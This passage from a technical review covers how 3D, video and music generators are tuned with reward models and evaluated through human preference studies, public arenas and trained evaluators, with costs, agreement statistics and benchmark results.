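$$\mathbb{E}\left[w(t)\left(\hat\epsilon-\epsilon-\lambda\frac{\partial r}{\partial x}\right)\frac{\partial x}{\partial\theta}\right]$$

where θ is the object, *x* the rendered picture, ε the added noise, ε̂ the predicted noise and *r* the reward. The constant λ sets the strength of the reward, and *w*(*t*) is a weight that depends on the amount of noise. The software moves the object against this gradient, which raises the reward. The image generator's weights don't change, so the reward works as a verifier that steers one object at a time, although researchers usually discuss such methods together with tuning.

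DreamReward's reward model, Reward3D, is ImageReward trained further on comparisons of 3D objects, and it takes in four views at once. Leng and colleagues tested DreamReward on MVDream with 200 prompts. The average PickScore, which comes from another evaluator trained on preferences between images, rose from 20.55 to 21.40. DreamReward's ImageReward score was also high, at 1.78, but that is weak evidence because Reward3D was trained from ImageReward.

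Leng and colleagues, who propose a rival method, found visible artefacts in DreamReward's objects. They blame the direct use of the reward model's gradient, which they say is unreliable on very noisy pictures because reward models are trained on clean ones.

Zhang and colleagues used 3DGen-Score in the same way to steer MVDream. They report less noise and better texture, but support this only with example pictures, not ratings or scores. When they made the reward too strong, the objects began to fall apart.

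### Rewards borrowed from image models

The main argument for using an image reward is that 3D preference data are scarce. Zhang and colleagues list only two earlier collections of comparisons, one with 234 pairs and one with about 25,300, of which only part is public. A reward that needs several views at once also takes a lot of memory, and DreamReward ran out of memory when Leng and colleagues tried to make more detailed objects. Image rewards avoid both problems, and in the tests above they judged some qualities well. ImageReward was nearly as good as Gen3DEval at judging how well objects matched the text, and it agreed with people on 75% of aesthetic comparisons in the *Eval3D* study.

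Preference Score Distillation (PSD), the method of Leng and colleagues, uses an image reward without applying its gradient to the object. Each step works as follows:

1. The software renders one view and makes two copies with different random noise.
2. The image generator predicts a clean picture from each copy.
3. The image reward, usually an evaluator called HPSv2.1, scores the two predictions and picks a winner.
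4. The software adjusts the object using the difference between the generator's noise predictions for the winner and the loser. The adjustment is larger when the two rewards are close.

To raise the reward, the method also adjusts the negative prompt, a numerical description of what the image generator should avoid. Adjusting it too quickly raised the reward further but made the objects look worse, so Leng and colleagues chose a slower rate.

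With HPSv2.1 as its reward, PSD raised MVDream's PickScore from 20.55 to 20.99, while DreamDPO, an earlier method that also uses an image reward, scored 20.48. In a study with about two dozen participants and 30 pairs of videos, people also preferred PSD's objects to those of MVDream, DreamDPO and DreamReward. Each comparison had only about ten pairs, enough to detect a large difference but not to measure it precisely.

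PSD scored higher on all five reported measures when Leng and colleagues replaced the borrowed reward, HPSv2.1, with Reward3D. PickScore reached 21.49, and a vision-language model's rating of how well the objects matched the text rose from 75.7 to 90.6. The 3D preference data therefore seem valuable when they are available, although this comparison again relies on scores of pictures.

Geometry tests the blind spots more directly. On Eval3D's geometric consistency, PSD with HPSv2.1 scored 81.0 and DreamReward scored 70.4, so a reward trained on 3D preferences, like DreamReward's, does not guarantee better shapes. But the two methods also apply their rewards differently, and Leng and colleagues give no score for MVDream without a reward. MVDream scored 85.8 in the study by Duggal and colleagues, but the set-ups differ too much to show whether PSD made the geometry better or worse.

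Repeated faces also persist when PSD is used with Stable Diffusion 2.1, an ordinary image generator. This is expected, because PSD's reward scores one view at a time and a second face looks as good as the first. In their most detailed pipeline, which builds the shape and then colours it, Leng and colleagues apply PSD only to the colouring, because the reward models were trained on colour pictures. The reward therefore can't repair the shape. The evidence supports borrowed rewards for appearance and prompt match, but ImageReward's 44% agreement with people on geometry gives little reason to expect the same for shape.

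### Scheduling several rewards

A developer can combine several rewards when one is incomplete, but averaging them lets the easiest one dominate. *OuroReward* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tunes on one quality after another. It takes its rewards from HyperScore and Rank2Score, two evaluators for text-to-3D output that use six rendered views. Each evaluator scores the match with the prompt, geometry, texture and overall quality separately, and the researchers tuned on one evaluator at a time.

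To choose the order, they ran five trial steps on each quality and measured how much improving it helped or harmed the others. The resulting order was overall quality, match with the prompt, geometry and texture. During training, the reward shifts gradually from the current quality to the next as the room for improvement shrinks. A second component selects prompts of suitable difficulty.

This method changes the generator's weights, unlike the methods above. The table shows results for the generator TRELLIS, tuned on HyperScore with GRPO or with DiffusionNFT, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The scores are averages over 1,000 test prompts. For the win rate, ten people ranked the objects for each of 300 prompts.

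| Version of TRELLIS | HyperScore (the reward) | Rank2Score | ImageReward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.466 | 3.713 | 0.362 | – |
| GRPO | 3.782 | 3.696 | 0.364 | 0.7% |
| DiffusionNFT | 4.050 | 3.798 | 0.467 | 3.3% |
| GRPO with OuroReward | 4.278 | 3.861 | 0.598 | 33.7% |
| DiffusionNFT with OuroReward | 4.483 | 3.937 | 0.662 | 62.3% |

Ordinary GRPO raised the reward it was trained on but barely changed the other two scores. On a second generator, Hunyuan3D-2.1, it raised HyperScore but lowered every other automatic score. With OuroReward, all the scores rose on both generators.

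The schedule itself accounts for much of the improvement. With Rank2Score as the reward and the same method of selecting prompts, averaging the four qualities gave 4.374 and scheduling them gave 4.525. Running the schedule backwards gave 4.361, slightly worse than averaging.

People clearly preferred the versions tuned with OuroReward to those tuned without it. But the four win rates add up to 100% and don't include the untuned generator, so the human study shows which way of tuning was best, but not whether any of them improved on the original. The only evidence on that question is other automatic scores, most of which also rely on rendered pictures.

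A generator can also exploit a score computed directly from the shape, though such a score would avoid the gaps between cameras. Uni3D compares a 3D shape with the prompt without rendering pictures. When Cui and colleagues tuned TRELLIS on it, the Uni3D score more than doubled, from 0.254 to 0.540, while Rank2Score rose only from 3.713 to 3.732 and the score from a prompted vision-language model from 6.483 to 6.501.

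## Collecting human judgements: cost, disagreement and protocol

Many of the human tests described so far covered only a few generators or a few dozen pairs of outputs, partly because human judgements are expensive. People also disagree, so a study needs more judgements than it would if everyone agreed. Better methods can remove some of this disagreement, but some of it reflects differences in what people like.

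### The cost of a full comparison

The ETH Zurich survey compared all 78 pairs of its 13 entries on 100 prompts and two criteria, which required 15,600 questions. Each question has two ten-second clips, so playing them all once takes about 87 hours, not counting time to think or replay. A fourteenth entry would add 2,600 questions.

All this work gives only 100 comparisons per pair of entries on each criterion. Suppose A would win a share *p* of all possible comparisons with B. To have an 80% chance of detecting that *p* differs from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

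$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^2$$

independent comparisons. That is about 47 if A wins 70% of the time, 194 if it wins 60% and 780 if it wins 55%. With 100 comparisons, a study can reliably detect only win rates of about 64% or more. A Bradley-Terry model improves on this, because it also uses each entry's results against all the others.

Comparisons aren't independent if they share raters or outputs. In the *WorldJen* study, three of the seven annotators cast 83% of the votes, and all the votes were on the same 300 videos. Collecting more votes on those videos would measure people's preferences among them more precisely, but wouldn't show how the generators perform on other prompts.

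Many papers omit the cost of collecting human judgements, but these four give a price or a time: the MusicPrefs study; *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a protocol called T2VHE; *SLVMEval* (2026), which covers long videos; and *WorldLens* (2025), which covers generated driving footage.

| Study | Each judgement | Number | Pay or time per judgement |
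|---|---|---|---|
| T2VHE crowd workers, Zhang and colleagues | Two videos, six questions | about 10,000 | $0.05 |
| MusicPrefs, Huang and colleagues | Two music clips, two questions | 2,520 | $0.40, median 68 seconds |
| *SLVMEval* | Two long videos | 3,793 | about $0.71 |
| *WorldLens* | One driving video | about 26,000 | 2 minutes 8 seconds |

The MusicPrefs rate works out at about $21 an hour. *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the crowd-work platform Prolific recommends paying at least $8 an hour. To earn $8 an hour at five cents a pair, a T2VHE worker would have had to watch two videos and answer six questions in about 22 seconds.

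At the MusicPrefs rate, 780 comparisons cost $312. Collecting that many for each of the 78 pairs of entries would cost about $24,000 and take about 1,150 hours.

Tuning needs far more scores than this. A GRPO run that makes 16 videos for each of 32 prompts at every step would need 512,000 scores over 1,000 steps. At the pace of the *WorldLens* annotators, people would take about 18,000 hours to provide them, or roughly nine years of full-time work for one person, and training would pause at every step until the scores arrived. Inbasekar and colleagues had Gemma 4, an open vision-language model, answer about 47,000 questions on their 300 videos in just over five hours, using eight GPUs.

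### Why people disagree

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Researchers should reduce the noise but record the signal.

Asking the same person the same question twice reveals inattention. One of Inbasekar and colleagues' annotators judged all 750 pairs twice and chose the same video on 89.7% of them, while different annotators agreed on 66.9%. If carelessness were the only cause of disagreement, people would agree with each other about as often as with themselves, so most of the disagreement must have had other causes. However, this annotator was a co-author and may have been more careful than most.

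Researchers can screen out careless raters with questions that have an obvious answer. The ETH Zurich survey asked people to choose between a good recording and white noise. In a listening test for *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026), four of the 84 people who finished failed at least two of three attention checks.

Some screening also removes differences in taste. For *MusicEval* (2025), 14 music professionals rated generated clips, and the researchers discarded the scores of any rater who gave one of several hidden real recordings less than 3 out of 5. But a careful listener may dislike a real recording, and listeners in the ETH Zurich survey preferred three commercial generators to real music. *MusicEval*'s other check, which compares a rater's scores for two samples that should score similarly, doesn't have this problem.

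Vague questions lead people to judge different things. For T2VHE, Zhang and colleagues gave raters a definition and worked examples for each question. "Motion quality", for example, covered both how fluid the movement was and whether there was enough of it. Among raters recruited by the lab, training raised Krippendorff's α from 0.16 to 0.32 for motion quality, from 0.22 to 0.34 for video quality and from 0.20 to 0.28 for overall preference. Trained raters also ranked the generators in the same order as crowd workers, while untrained raters did not, but the crowd workers had received the same training. The results therefore show that shared instructions make raters' answers more similar, but don't establish whether those answers are closer to what ordinary viewers think.

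Narrow questions can also raise agreement. *LabInstruct* (2026), a benchmark of instructional videos for laboratory work, breaks each judgement into checklist items that raters mark as yes, no or unjudgeable. Two raters gave the same answer 80.7% of the time, with a Fleiss' κ of 0.57. Checklists are better suited to laboratory procedures, which have correct steps, than to songs.

Differing use of scales adds disagreement too, which researchers can avoid by asking only for a winner.

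People also disagree because one output can be better in one respect and worse in another. MusicPrefs listeners gave the same answer for fidelity and musicality on only 61% of pairs, compared with about 35% expected by chance. If asked for a single overall choice, two listeners could hear the same strengths and faults and still choose differently. Asking about each quality separately removes this source of disagreement, but someone must then decide how much each quality counts.

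Even raters who pay attention and understand the question can disagree because their tastes differ. In a listening test for *MusiChat* (2026), which turns lyrics into melodies, listeners were grouped by whether they had no musical training, some training or extensive experience, and each group rated a different system most natural on average. The groups had only 9, 18 and 8 people, so the pattern may be due to chance. *Beyond File-Level Splits* had a better design for testing such differences, with 40 listeners from each of two musical backgrounds and five ratings of every excerpt from each group.

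That study also let listeners answer "unable to judge". They chose it in 607 of 4,800 harmony ratings but only 24 rhythm ratings. Without this option, many of the 607 answers would have been guesses, and the researchers might have mistaken them for differences in taste.

A study can report high agreement without having reduced the noise. *UVE* (2025) had its own authors label pairs of videos and discard any they could not judge confidently. Fleiss' κ on the remaining pairs was 0.80, but testing a score on them leaves out the difficult cases. *WorldReasonBench* (2026) sends videos with widely differing ratings to additional annotators. It reports an α of 0.74 after this step, so the figure does not measure initial agreement.

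### What published studies ask

*Evaluating the Evaluation of Music Generation Models with Generative Psychometrics* (Silveira, Morais and colleagues, 2026) examines 150 papers on music generation from the ISMIR conference between 2020 and 2025. Most of the papers did not give the exact wording of their questions, and only five had working links to the original questionnaires.

The researchers extracted 284 questions and had a language model put them into a standard form. If a paper mentioned only "creativity", for example, the question became "rate the generation quality in terms of creativity". They converted each question into an embedding and removed near-duplicates, which left 57. A clustering algorithm sorted these into six groups, which one of the researchers, a music professor, named rhythm, melody, audio, composition, structure and lyrics.

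The analysis used only the wording of the questions, not anyone's ratings. Two questions can be worded alike and still get different answers, and listeners may not be able to separate two qualities that the questions describe differently. Rewriting the questions in a standard form may also have made some look more alike than they were. The groups stayed stable when the researchers resampled the data, but this shows only that the wording clusters consistently.

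The results also reflect what these papers studied. The most typical rhythm question asks whether a generated drummer keeps a steady tempo, which makes no sense for a solo violin. The most typical composition question is "I like this composition", which measures overall liking rather than a property of the piece. Harmony has no group of its own because the software removed questions about it as redundant or placed them in other groups. The six groups could serve as a checklist for designing a questionnaire, but Silveira and colleagues leave it to future listening tests to show whether people perceive these six qualities separately.

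Research on video had similar gaps in 2024. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 89 papers for T2VHE and found that 44 used only automatic scores. Only eight papers trained the raters they had recruited themselves, and only two checked how well raters agreed. None shared the code for its rating interface.

### Ranking generators with fewer comparisons

T2VHE also reduces the number of comparisons. It first uses automatic scores to select pairs of videos that seem close in quality, and people judge 200 of these. Software then estimates each generator's strength, updates the estimates after every batch and skips pairs whose generators have estimates that are far apart. Judging stops when the ranking has stayed the same for several batches.

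In a test on five generators, including Gen-2 and Pika, each rater judged 1,068 pairs on average instead of 2,000, and the final ranking did not change. About three-quarters of the skipped pairs involved Gen-2, the clear leader, so its score was less precise than the others', though its first place was secure.

More recent studies keep the idea but use different methods. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026) tracks an estimated quality and an uncertainty for each generator, and favours pairs that have similar estimated quality or include a generator with few comparisons. It also monitors how much the ranking changes between checkpoints. However, a ranking can stay the same for a while by chance, and two equally good generators may keep swapping places.

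*4DCodeBench* (2026) compares reconstructions of moving 3D scenes by 17 models. It chooses the pairs for which one more vote should reduce the uncertainty most, and gives less weight to votes on pairs that it was more likely to choose, so that the selection doesn't distort the ranking.

*YoCausal* (2026) collects fewer votes. It compares 13 video generators, the same number of entries as the ETH Zurich survey, but covers all 78 pairs with 1,000 judgements from 40 people. That is about 13 judgements per pair, which can separate the best generators from the worst but not those of similar quality.

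Another way to save effort is to show several outputs at once, as *K-Sort Arena* (2024) does. Someone who ranks four videos settles the order of six pairs, although these results are not independent.

All these methods save effort when the goal is to rank generators. They help less with collecting preferences for an evaluator, which has to learn about individual outputs.

### Scales, choices and ties

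Zhang and colleagues chose comparisons for T2VHE because they considered ratings noisier. But trained people can rate consistently. For *VideoScore2* (2025), 15 annotators worked from checklists and practised in rounds of 30 to 50 videos. In two trials of 30 videos each, α for their 1-to-5 scores was between 0.78 and 0.92. The videos and questions differed from T2VHE's, so this does not show that ratings are better than comparisons.

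Comparisons can also hide failure. In *AVGen-Bench* (2026), annotators compare videos for speech quality and overall meaning, but rate any text in a video as good, OK or poor. If the text in both videos were gibberish, a comparison would record only a tie. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) collects both ratings and comparisons, and uses the ratings to resolve contradictions between the two.

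The format may also change what people notice. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of infographics, cites evidence that when people have to choose, they attend first to the most conspicuous feature. If the same is true of video, bright colours could influence people more in a side-by-side choice than in ordinary viewing.

Allowing ties avoids forced guesses, but discarding them afterwards, as the MusicPrefs researchers did, wastes judgements that a study has paid for.

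The Rao-Kupper model, which T2VHE uses, keeps the ties. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with a constant θ of at least 1:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{p_A}{p_A+\theta p_B}$$

Here *p<sub>A</sub>* and *p<sub>B</sub>* are the generators' strengths, and the probability of a tie is 1 minus the two win probabilities. If the strengths are equal and θ is 1.5, each generator wins 40% of comparisons and 20% are ties. If θ is 1, there are no ties and the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

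Ties can be informative. In *Beyond Prompt Imitation* (2026), most raters had no preference on 14% of the pairs whose automatic scores were closest, compared with at most 3% of other pairs. But how often people choose a tie also depends on their instructions. *YuE* (2025) told annotators to use ties as little as possible, so its tie rate isn't comparable with one from a study that offered ties freely.

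The order of the outputs also affects people's judgements. When MusicPrefs listeners chose a winner for musicality, they picked the second clip 52.4% of the time. The researchers had randomised the order, which stops this bias from favouring any generator.

### Crowd workers and experts

T2VHE found that ordinary questions about video quality do not require specialists, since trained lab recruits and crowd workers produced the same ranking. *GenAI Arena* (2024), which collects public votes on images and videos, had experts review 350 votes. The experts judged 93% of them at least "vaguely reasonable", but this is a lenient test, because either choice can be reasonable when two outputs are similar in quality.

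Experts are more useful when the intended use depends on something most people don't notice, such as whether an animator could work with a 3D object. But they also have their own tastes. All the voters for *K-Sort Arena*'s early leaderboards were professors and graduate students in visual generation, who may spot familiar artefacts sooner than the public and care more about them.

For the ETH Zurich survey, Grötschla and colleagues limited their crowd sample to fluent English speakers aged 18 to 34 who used music streaming services. Their ranking may not hold for older listeners or for people who mostly hear music in other languages.

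### Public arenas

A fixed study asks selected people to judge outputs for selected prompts, then ends. An arena is a website where anyone can compare outputs from anonymous generators, and its ranking changes as votes come in. Kim, Chi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Music Arena* that paid listening tests cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, are too different to compare and put people in artificial situations. Music Arena's users write their own prompts, hear two tracks for free and can then vote for either track, a tie or "both are bad".

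Music Arena uses a language model to reject prompts that refer to copyrighted music or artists, so its votes don't show how well generators imitate a named singer. Users can vote after hearing four seconds of each track, which is too early to judge a chorus or an ending. Kim and colleagues also expect American users and AI enthusiasts to be overrepresented.

The number of votes is still modest. *APEX* (2026) took four months of Music Arena data and kept 1,259 votes with a clear winner and usable audio. They covered eight generators, or 28 possible pairings, so each pairing had an average of 45 votes.

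Different generators also receive different requests. *TuneJury* (2026) notes that Suno and Udio dominate the Music Arena pairs with lyrics. An evaluator trained on these votes could therefore learn to reward any request for lyrics without learning to recognise good singing.

A single vote also combines judgements of several qualities. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) finds that Music Arena votes depend mostly on musicality and much less on how well the music matches the prompt. However, an evaluator predicted the scores for both qualities, so the prompt match may look unimportant partly because the evaluator predicts it badly.

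The firm Artificial Analysis runs a separate music arena. According to the *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report* (2026), the arena draws on a curated pool of prompts and reviewed user submissions, and evens out the tracks' loudness. Each generator writes its own lyrics, so a vote may reward better lyrics instead of better music.

Video arenas collect far more votes. In June 2025, *Seedance 1.0* (2025) reported that its generator had appeared in 6,337 comparisons in Artificial Analysis's text-to-video arena. Its Elo score was 1,314, with a margin of ±12. On this scale, a 35-point lead corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. A month later, *Waver* (2025) showed 23,719 appearances and a margin of ±6, roughly the halving expected from nearly four times as many votes.

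Over the same month, however, the score fell to 1,286, a larger drop than either margin would suggest. The margins cover only the randomness of the votes, but an Elo score also depends on the whole pool of competitors, and the mix of voters and prompts may have changed too. In July the leaderboard labelled Veo 3 "No Audio", so its rank did not reflect its soundtracks.

Arena, formerly LMArena, asks people for one overall vote between two anonymous videos. *Seedance 2.0* (2026) presents this as an advantage, because a single ranking covers picture quality, motion and the match with the prompt. But developers can't tell from that ranking which of the three needs work. The leaderboard lists scores and vote counts but not who voted.

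The largest 3D arena shows how much the display can affect votes. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) analysed 123,243 votes from 8,096 users on 19 generators. TRELLIS can output an object either as a mesh, a surface made of polygons, or as Gaussian splats. The site shows splats in bright, fixed colours and meshes under simulated lighting. The splat version scored 78 Elo points higher, which corresponds to winning 61% of comparisons with the mesh version.

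3D Arena's votes also don't reflect what professionals need. Animators want clean meshes, but an entry that rebuilds InstantMesh's objects with simpler, tidier polygons won only 19% of its comparisons, while InstantMesh itself won 64%. Users could inspect the wireframe but had little guidance on what to judge. The prompts are 100 generated pictures of single objects on white backgrounds, so the ranking doesn't cover photographs, text prompts or whole scenes.

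Ebert's check for fraud also misses users who cast few votes. It flags users whose votes differ so much from the majority's that the difference would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times, and it flagged 31 accounts. The median user cast only eight votes. If each vote were a coin flip, a user would go against the majority all eight times about once in 256 times, so the test could not flag such a user. It also can't distinguish a cheat from someone with unusual taste.

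3DGen-Arena, the public site that Zhang and colleagues built for 3DGen-Bench, deals with some of these problems. Voters judge five criteria separately and see videos of each object from all sides, including one without its colours. But they can't turn the object themselves, and the site collected only 8,045 votes. A newer arena, described in *3DCodeBench* (2026), compares 12 models that build objects by writing code. It collected about 2,500 votes, an average of about 38 per pair of models.

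## Evaluators trained on human preferences

A tuning run can need half a million scores, far more than people can supply, so developers train evaluators to predict people's judgements. An evaluator needs human judgements only for training, and can then score new outputs quickly. MuQ-Eval, for example, takes 35 milliseconds per ten-second music clip. An evaluator's usefulness depends on how well it predicts judgements of outputs from prompts and generators that were not in its training data.

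### A backbone, a head and a loss

Most evaluators have two parts. The backbone is a large pretrained network that turns a clip into embeddings, and the head is a small network that turns the embeddings into one or more scores. Evaluators for 3D objects, such as 3DGen-Score, have the same parts but take rendered views as input. Developers often freeze the backbone and train only the head. According to *TuneJury*, which presents a music evaluator of the same name, training the head takes minutes on a mid-range graphics processor.

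If the training data are comparisons, the loss comes from the Bradley-Terry formula. With *s<sub>w</sub>* for the score of the clip that a person chose and *s<sub>l</sub>* for the score of the other clip, it is

$$L = -\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_w-s_l)}}$$

Suppose an untrained head gives clip A a score of 0.9 and clip B a score of 0.4. The formula predicts that A wins 62% of the time. The loss is −ln 0.62, or 0.47, if the listener chose A, and −ln 0.38, or 0.97, if the listener chose B. Training changes the head's weights to reduce the loss, which raises the chosen clip's score and lowers the other's. The change is larger when the prediction was wrong. TuneJury counts a tie as half a win for each clip, so the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal.

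Only the difference between the scores affects this loss. Adding 10 to every score wouldn't change the loss, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that a clip is good.

Ratings fix the scale of an evaluator's scores. *CMI-RewardBench* trains its music evaluator, CMI-RM, on both ratings and preference comparisons. For a clip with a rating, it converts the raw score *s* into a prediction between 1 and 5. At the start of this training, the prediction is 3 + 2 tanh(0.2*s*), so a raw score of 2 becomes 3.76. If people rated the clip 4, the loss is the squared error, 0.24², or about 0.06.

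An evaluator can learn from few ratings. Zhu and colleagues trained versions of MuQ-Eval on subsets of their data. With 100 rated clips and a frozen backbone, the scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.64 with people's ratings of other clips. When training also slightly adjusted the backbone, the correlation was 0.76. With the full set of about 1,540 clips, both versions reached 0.84.

### Four video evaluators on VideoGen-RewardBench

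*Thinking with Frames* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts VideoScore, which learned from human ratings, with VideoReward, which learned from comparisons. VideoScore uses a regression layer to score each of several properties. VideoScore2 also learned from ratings, but writes out its reasoning before giving scores. VideoReward's loss extends the Bradley-Terry formula to ties, as the Rao-Kupper model does. VisionReward answers many narrow yes-or-no questions about a video and adds up the answers with weights fitted to human preferences.

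VideoGen-RewardBench tests such evaluators on more than 26,500 pairs of videos. People compared the videos in each pair on visual quality, motion quality and match with the prompt, the same three properties that VideoReward scores. The evaluator has to pick the winner that people chose. *RewardVerse* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two of these properties, including results for its own evaluator, also called RewardVerse. The table gives pairwise accuracy on pairs for which people chose a winner.

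| Evaluator | Match with prompt | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 50.3% | 47.7% |
| VideoScore2 | 49.7% | 63.0% |
| VisionReward | 61.1% | 59.0% |
| RewardVerse | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| VideoReward | 72.2% | 75.6% |

VideoScore does no better than guessing on either property, though frequent ties between an evaluator's scores may explain some of the low figures. When pairs that people rated as ties are included, even VideoReward falls to 53.8% and 59.6%. The table leaves out motion quality, the property that FVD and VBench measure worst.

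VideoReward leads partly because its developers also built the benchmark, so Tang and colleagues treat its result as an upper bound. It loses its lead on EvalVerse, a benchmark of cinematic video in which people rate each video on 16 attributes. Across the ten attributes that all the evaluators cover, the average Spearman correlation with people's ratings is 0.45 for RewardVerse, 0.43 for VideoScore2, 0.40 for VideoReward, 0.35 for VisionReward and 0.13 for VideoScore. RewardVerse has an advantage here because its training pairs cover EvalVerse's attributes. Evaluators tend to do best on data like their own training data, so the leader on one benchmark may not be the best choice for a different kind of video.

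### Evaluators that write criteria or reasons first

A vision-language model that gives a score directly tends to score higher than people do and to give the same scores repeatedly. Tang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate 240 videos from 1 to 5. Its ratings averaged 4.75, about 1.1 points above people's, with a standard deviation of only 0.20. It gave the two videos different ratings in only 58 of 240 pairs.

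Most of these ties disappear if the software calculates an expected rating from the model's probabilities instead of using the number it writes. Suppose the model gives one video probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5, and another video 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. It would probably write "4" for both, but the expected ratings are 4.1 and 3.9. With this change, Qwen2.5-VL-7B separated 239 of the 240 pairs and agreed with people on 79.5% of them.

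RewardVerse, published in September 2026, adds a rubric. The model first uses the prompt and the property being judged to write a list of weighted criteria with scoring tips. It doesn't receive the video until it has written the list, so it can't choose criteria that favour the video. It then scores the video on each criterion using expected ratings, and the final score is the weighted average.

The model learned from only 480 human comparisons, 30 for each of EvalVerse's 16 attributes. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted rubrics for these comparisons, and the researchers kept a rubric only if scoring with it reproduced the human choice. They trained the model to score with these rubrics, then rewarded it for writing rubrics that separated the preferred video from the rejected one. For scoring, they instead trained it to match the size of the gap in people's ratings, because it could increase the rubric-writing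 reward just by exaggerating the gap between the two videos' scores.

Rubrics improved results only when combined with training. Adding them to the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly doubled the spread of its expected ratings, but its agreement with people on the 240 pairs fell from 79.5% to 75.4%, or about ten pairs. After training on the 480 comparisons, the full method reached an average correlation of 0.42 across all 16 attributes, compared with 0.35 for a version without rubrics. Some of that gain may come from information from Gemini, which wrote the first rubrics.

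Other evaluators reason about small parts of a video. Wang, Liao and colleagues built REACT, which examines single frames for extra limbs, deformed faces and objects that pass through each other. They argue that existing video evaluators miss such faults by sampling only about two frames per second. REACT learned from about 15,000 pairs of frames in which annotators had marked the faults. It examines frames one at a time, so it can't tell whether they are in the right order.

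*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents an evaluator for videos in which the camera should follow a series of commands, such as moving forward or turning left. The evaluator splits two such videos into segments of four commands, compares them segment by segment, and picks the video that wins more segments. On 760 pairs, it agreed with people more often than GPT-5.5 did, by 3.4 percentage points on following the commands, 3.6 on motion and 1.5 on appearance. The lead on appearance amounts to about 11 pairs, which could be due to chance. Most of the evaluator's training labels came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, with corrections by an agent based on GPT-5.5 and some human review, so it learned human preferences mostly through other models' judgments.

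### General models as judges on WorldRewardBench

*WorldReasonBench*, published in May 2026, includes WorldRewardBench, a set of about 6,000 comparisons for testing general models as judges. Each video starts from a given picture and should show what happens next, such as how an apple moves after it leaves the branch. Fifteen annotators rated the videos on reasoning, consistency over time and appearance. Each video's total combines these ratings, with reasoning counting most, and the video with the higher total wins the pair. A judge therefore has to predict which video people rated higher overall, which is a different task from predicting which one they would pick when choosing directly between the two.

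The best judge, the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, picked the winner in 74.4% of pairs without ties. The larger Qwen3.5-27B reached 73.1%, GPT-5.4 71.4% and Gemini 3.1 Flash 63.0%. The models were not all given the same number of frames, so the differences don't come only from their abilities. Qwen3.5-27B reached only 67.6% when it scored each video separately, and did better when it compared two videos directly.

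These averages combine easy and hard pairs. The judge was right 89.1% of the time when people's ratings of the two videos differed by more than 1.5 points, but 47.5% of the time when they differed by 0.5 points or less. A generator's outputs for one prompt are often close in quality, so the lower figure may be the better guide for tuning.

The judge was also unreliable at ranking the best generators. *WorldReasonBench* reports a Spearman correlation of 0.804 between the judge's ranking and people's over 11 entries, but the correlation calculated from the published ranks is 0.76. That correlation comes mostly from separating six commercial entries from five weaker open ones. Among the six commercial entries, it is −0.37. The judge ranked two versions of Sora 2 first, while people ranked them fifth and sixth. *WorldReasonBench* attributes this partly to the fact that the judge received eight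 frames of every video, whatever its length. Sora's longer videos then seemed to contain more events, and the frames did not capture the smooth motion of Seedance 2.0, which people ranked first.

A more structured method worked better: a model answered prepared questions about each video, and the researchers checked its answers against a key. The resulting ranking correlated with people's ranking at 0.955 across all 11 entries and at about 0.83 across the six commercial ones. But someone has to write and check questions for every prompt, so the method doesn't extend easily to prompts that users make up.

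### Music evaluators

TuneJury, released in June 2026, uses two frozen networks, MERT and CLAP. Both embed the clip, and CLAP also embeds the prompt. A head with about 2.8 million trainable weights converts these embeddings, 2,048 numbers in total, into a single score.

The head was trained on 17,554 human preference pairs. About 12,500 come from the ETH Zurich survey, and the rest from MusicPrefs, Music Arena and SongEval. SongEval contains ratings rather than comparisons, so its pairs were made from songs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point.

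On 2,035 pairs kept out of training, TuneJury picked the clip people preferred 70.9% of the time. It was right on 90.8% of the pairs from SongEval, which are easier because they leave out songs of similar quality, and on about 68% of the rest. TuneJury was more accurate when its scores for the two clips were further apart. It was right 46% of the time when the scores differed by less than 0.13, and 97% of the time when they differed by more than 2.64.

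TuneJury relies almost entirely on the audio. A version that received only the prompt was right 51.5% of the time, while one that received only CLAP's embedding of the audio did about as well as the full model. TuneJury can also score non-musical sounds above some real recordings. Without a prompt, a steady 1,760-hertz tone scored −0.07, slightly above the average of −0.18 for 20 real recordings. Silence scored −1.05, higher than the worst of those recordings. Such errors rarely matter when TuneJury compares ordinary clips, but developers also use it to select clips and fine-tune generators, which can favor clips that it overrates.

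To estimate how well a person would do, two of TuneJury's authors labelled the same 30 Music Arena pairs without seeing the votes. They matched the votes on 19 and 21 pairs, or 63% and 70%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 46% to 78% and 52% to 83%. TuneJury matched 71.9% of the votes on the full set of 1,340 pairs, but 30 pairs are far too few to show that it does as well as a person. The two authors agreed with each other on 26 of the 30 pairs, more often than with the votes, so they may have listened for different things than Music Arena's users do.

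The other evaluators differ in their training data and in what they take in:

- **CMI-RM** takes a text prompt, lyrics and a reference recording as well as the clip, and scores musicality and match with the prompt separately. It first learned from about 110,000 pairs that Qwen3-Omni had labelled, then from 6,647 human comparisons and ratings. The researchers presented each of Qwen3-Omni's pairs in both orders and kept only those with the same winner both times.
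- **SongEval-RM** learned from SongEval's ratings of full songs. It takes only the audio and gives five scores, one of them for musicality.
- **MuQ-Eval** also takes only the audio, and learned from the ratings in *MusicEval*.

*TuneJury* compares them on three sets of human judgements. CMI-Pref contains comparisons collected for *CMI-RewardBench*. PAM contains ratings of 500 clips from four generators and real recordings.

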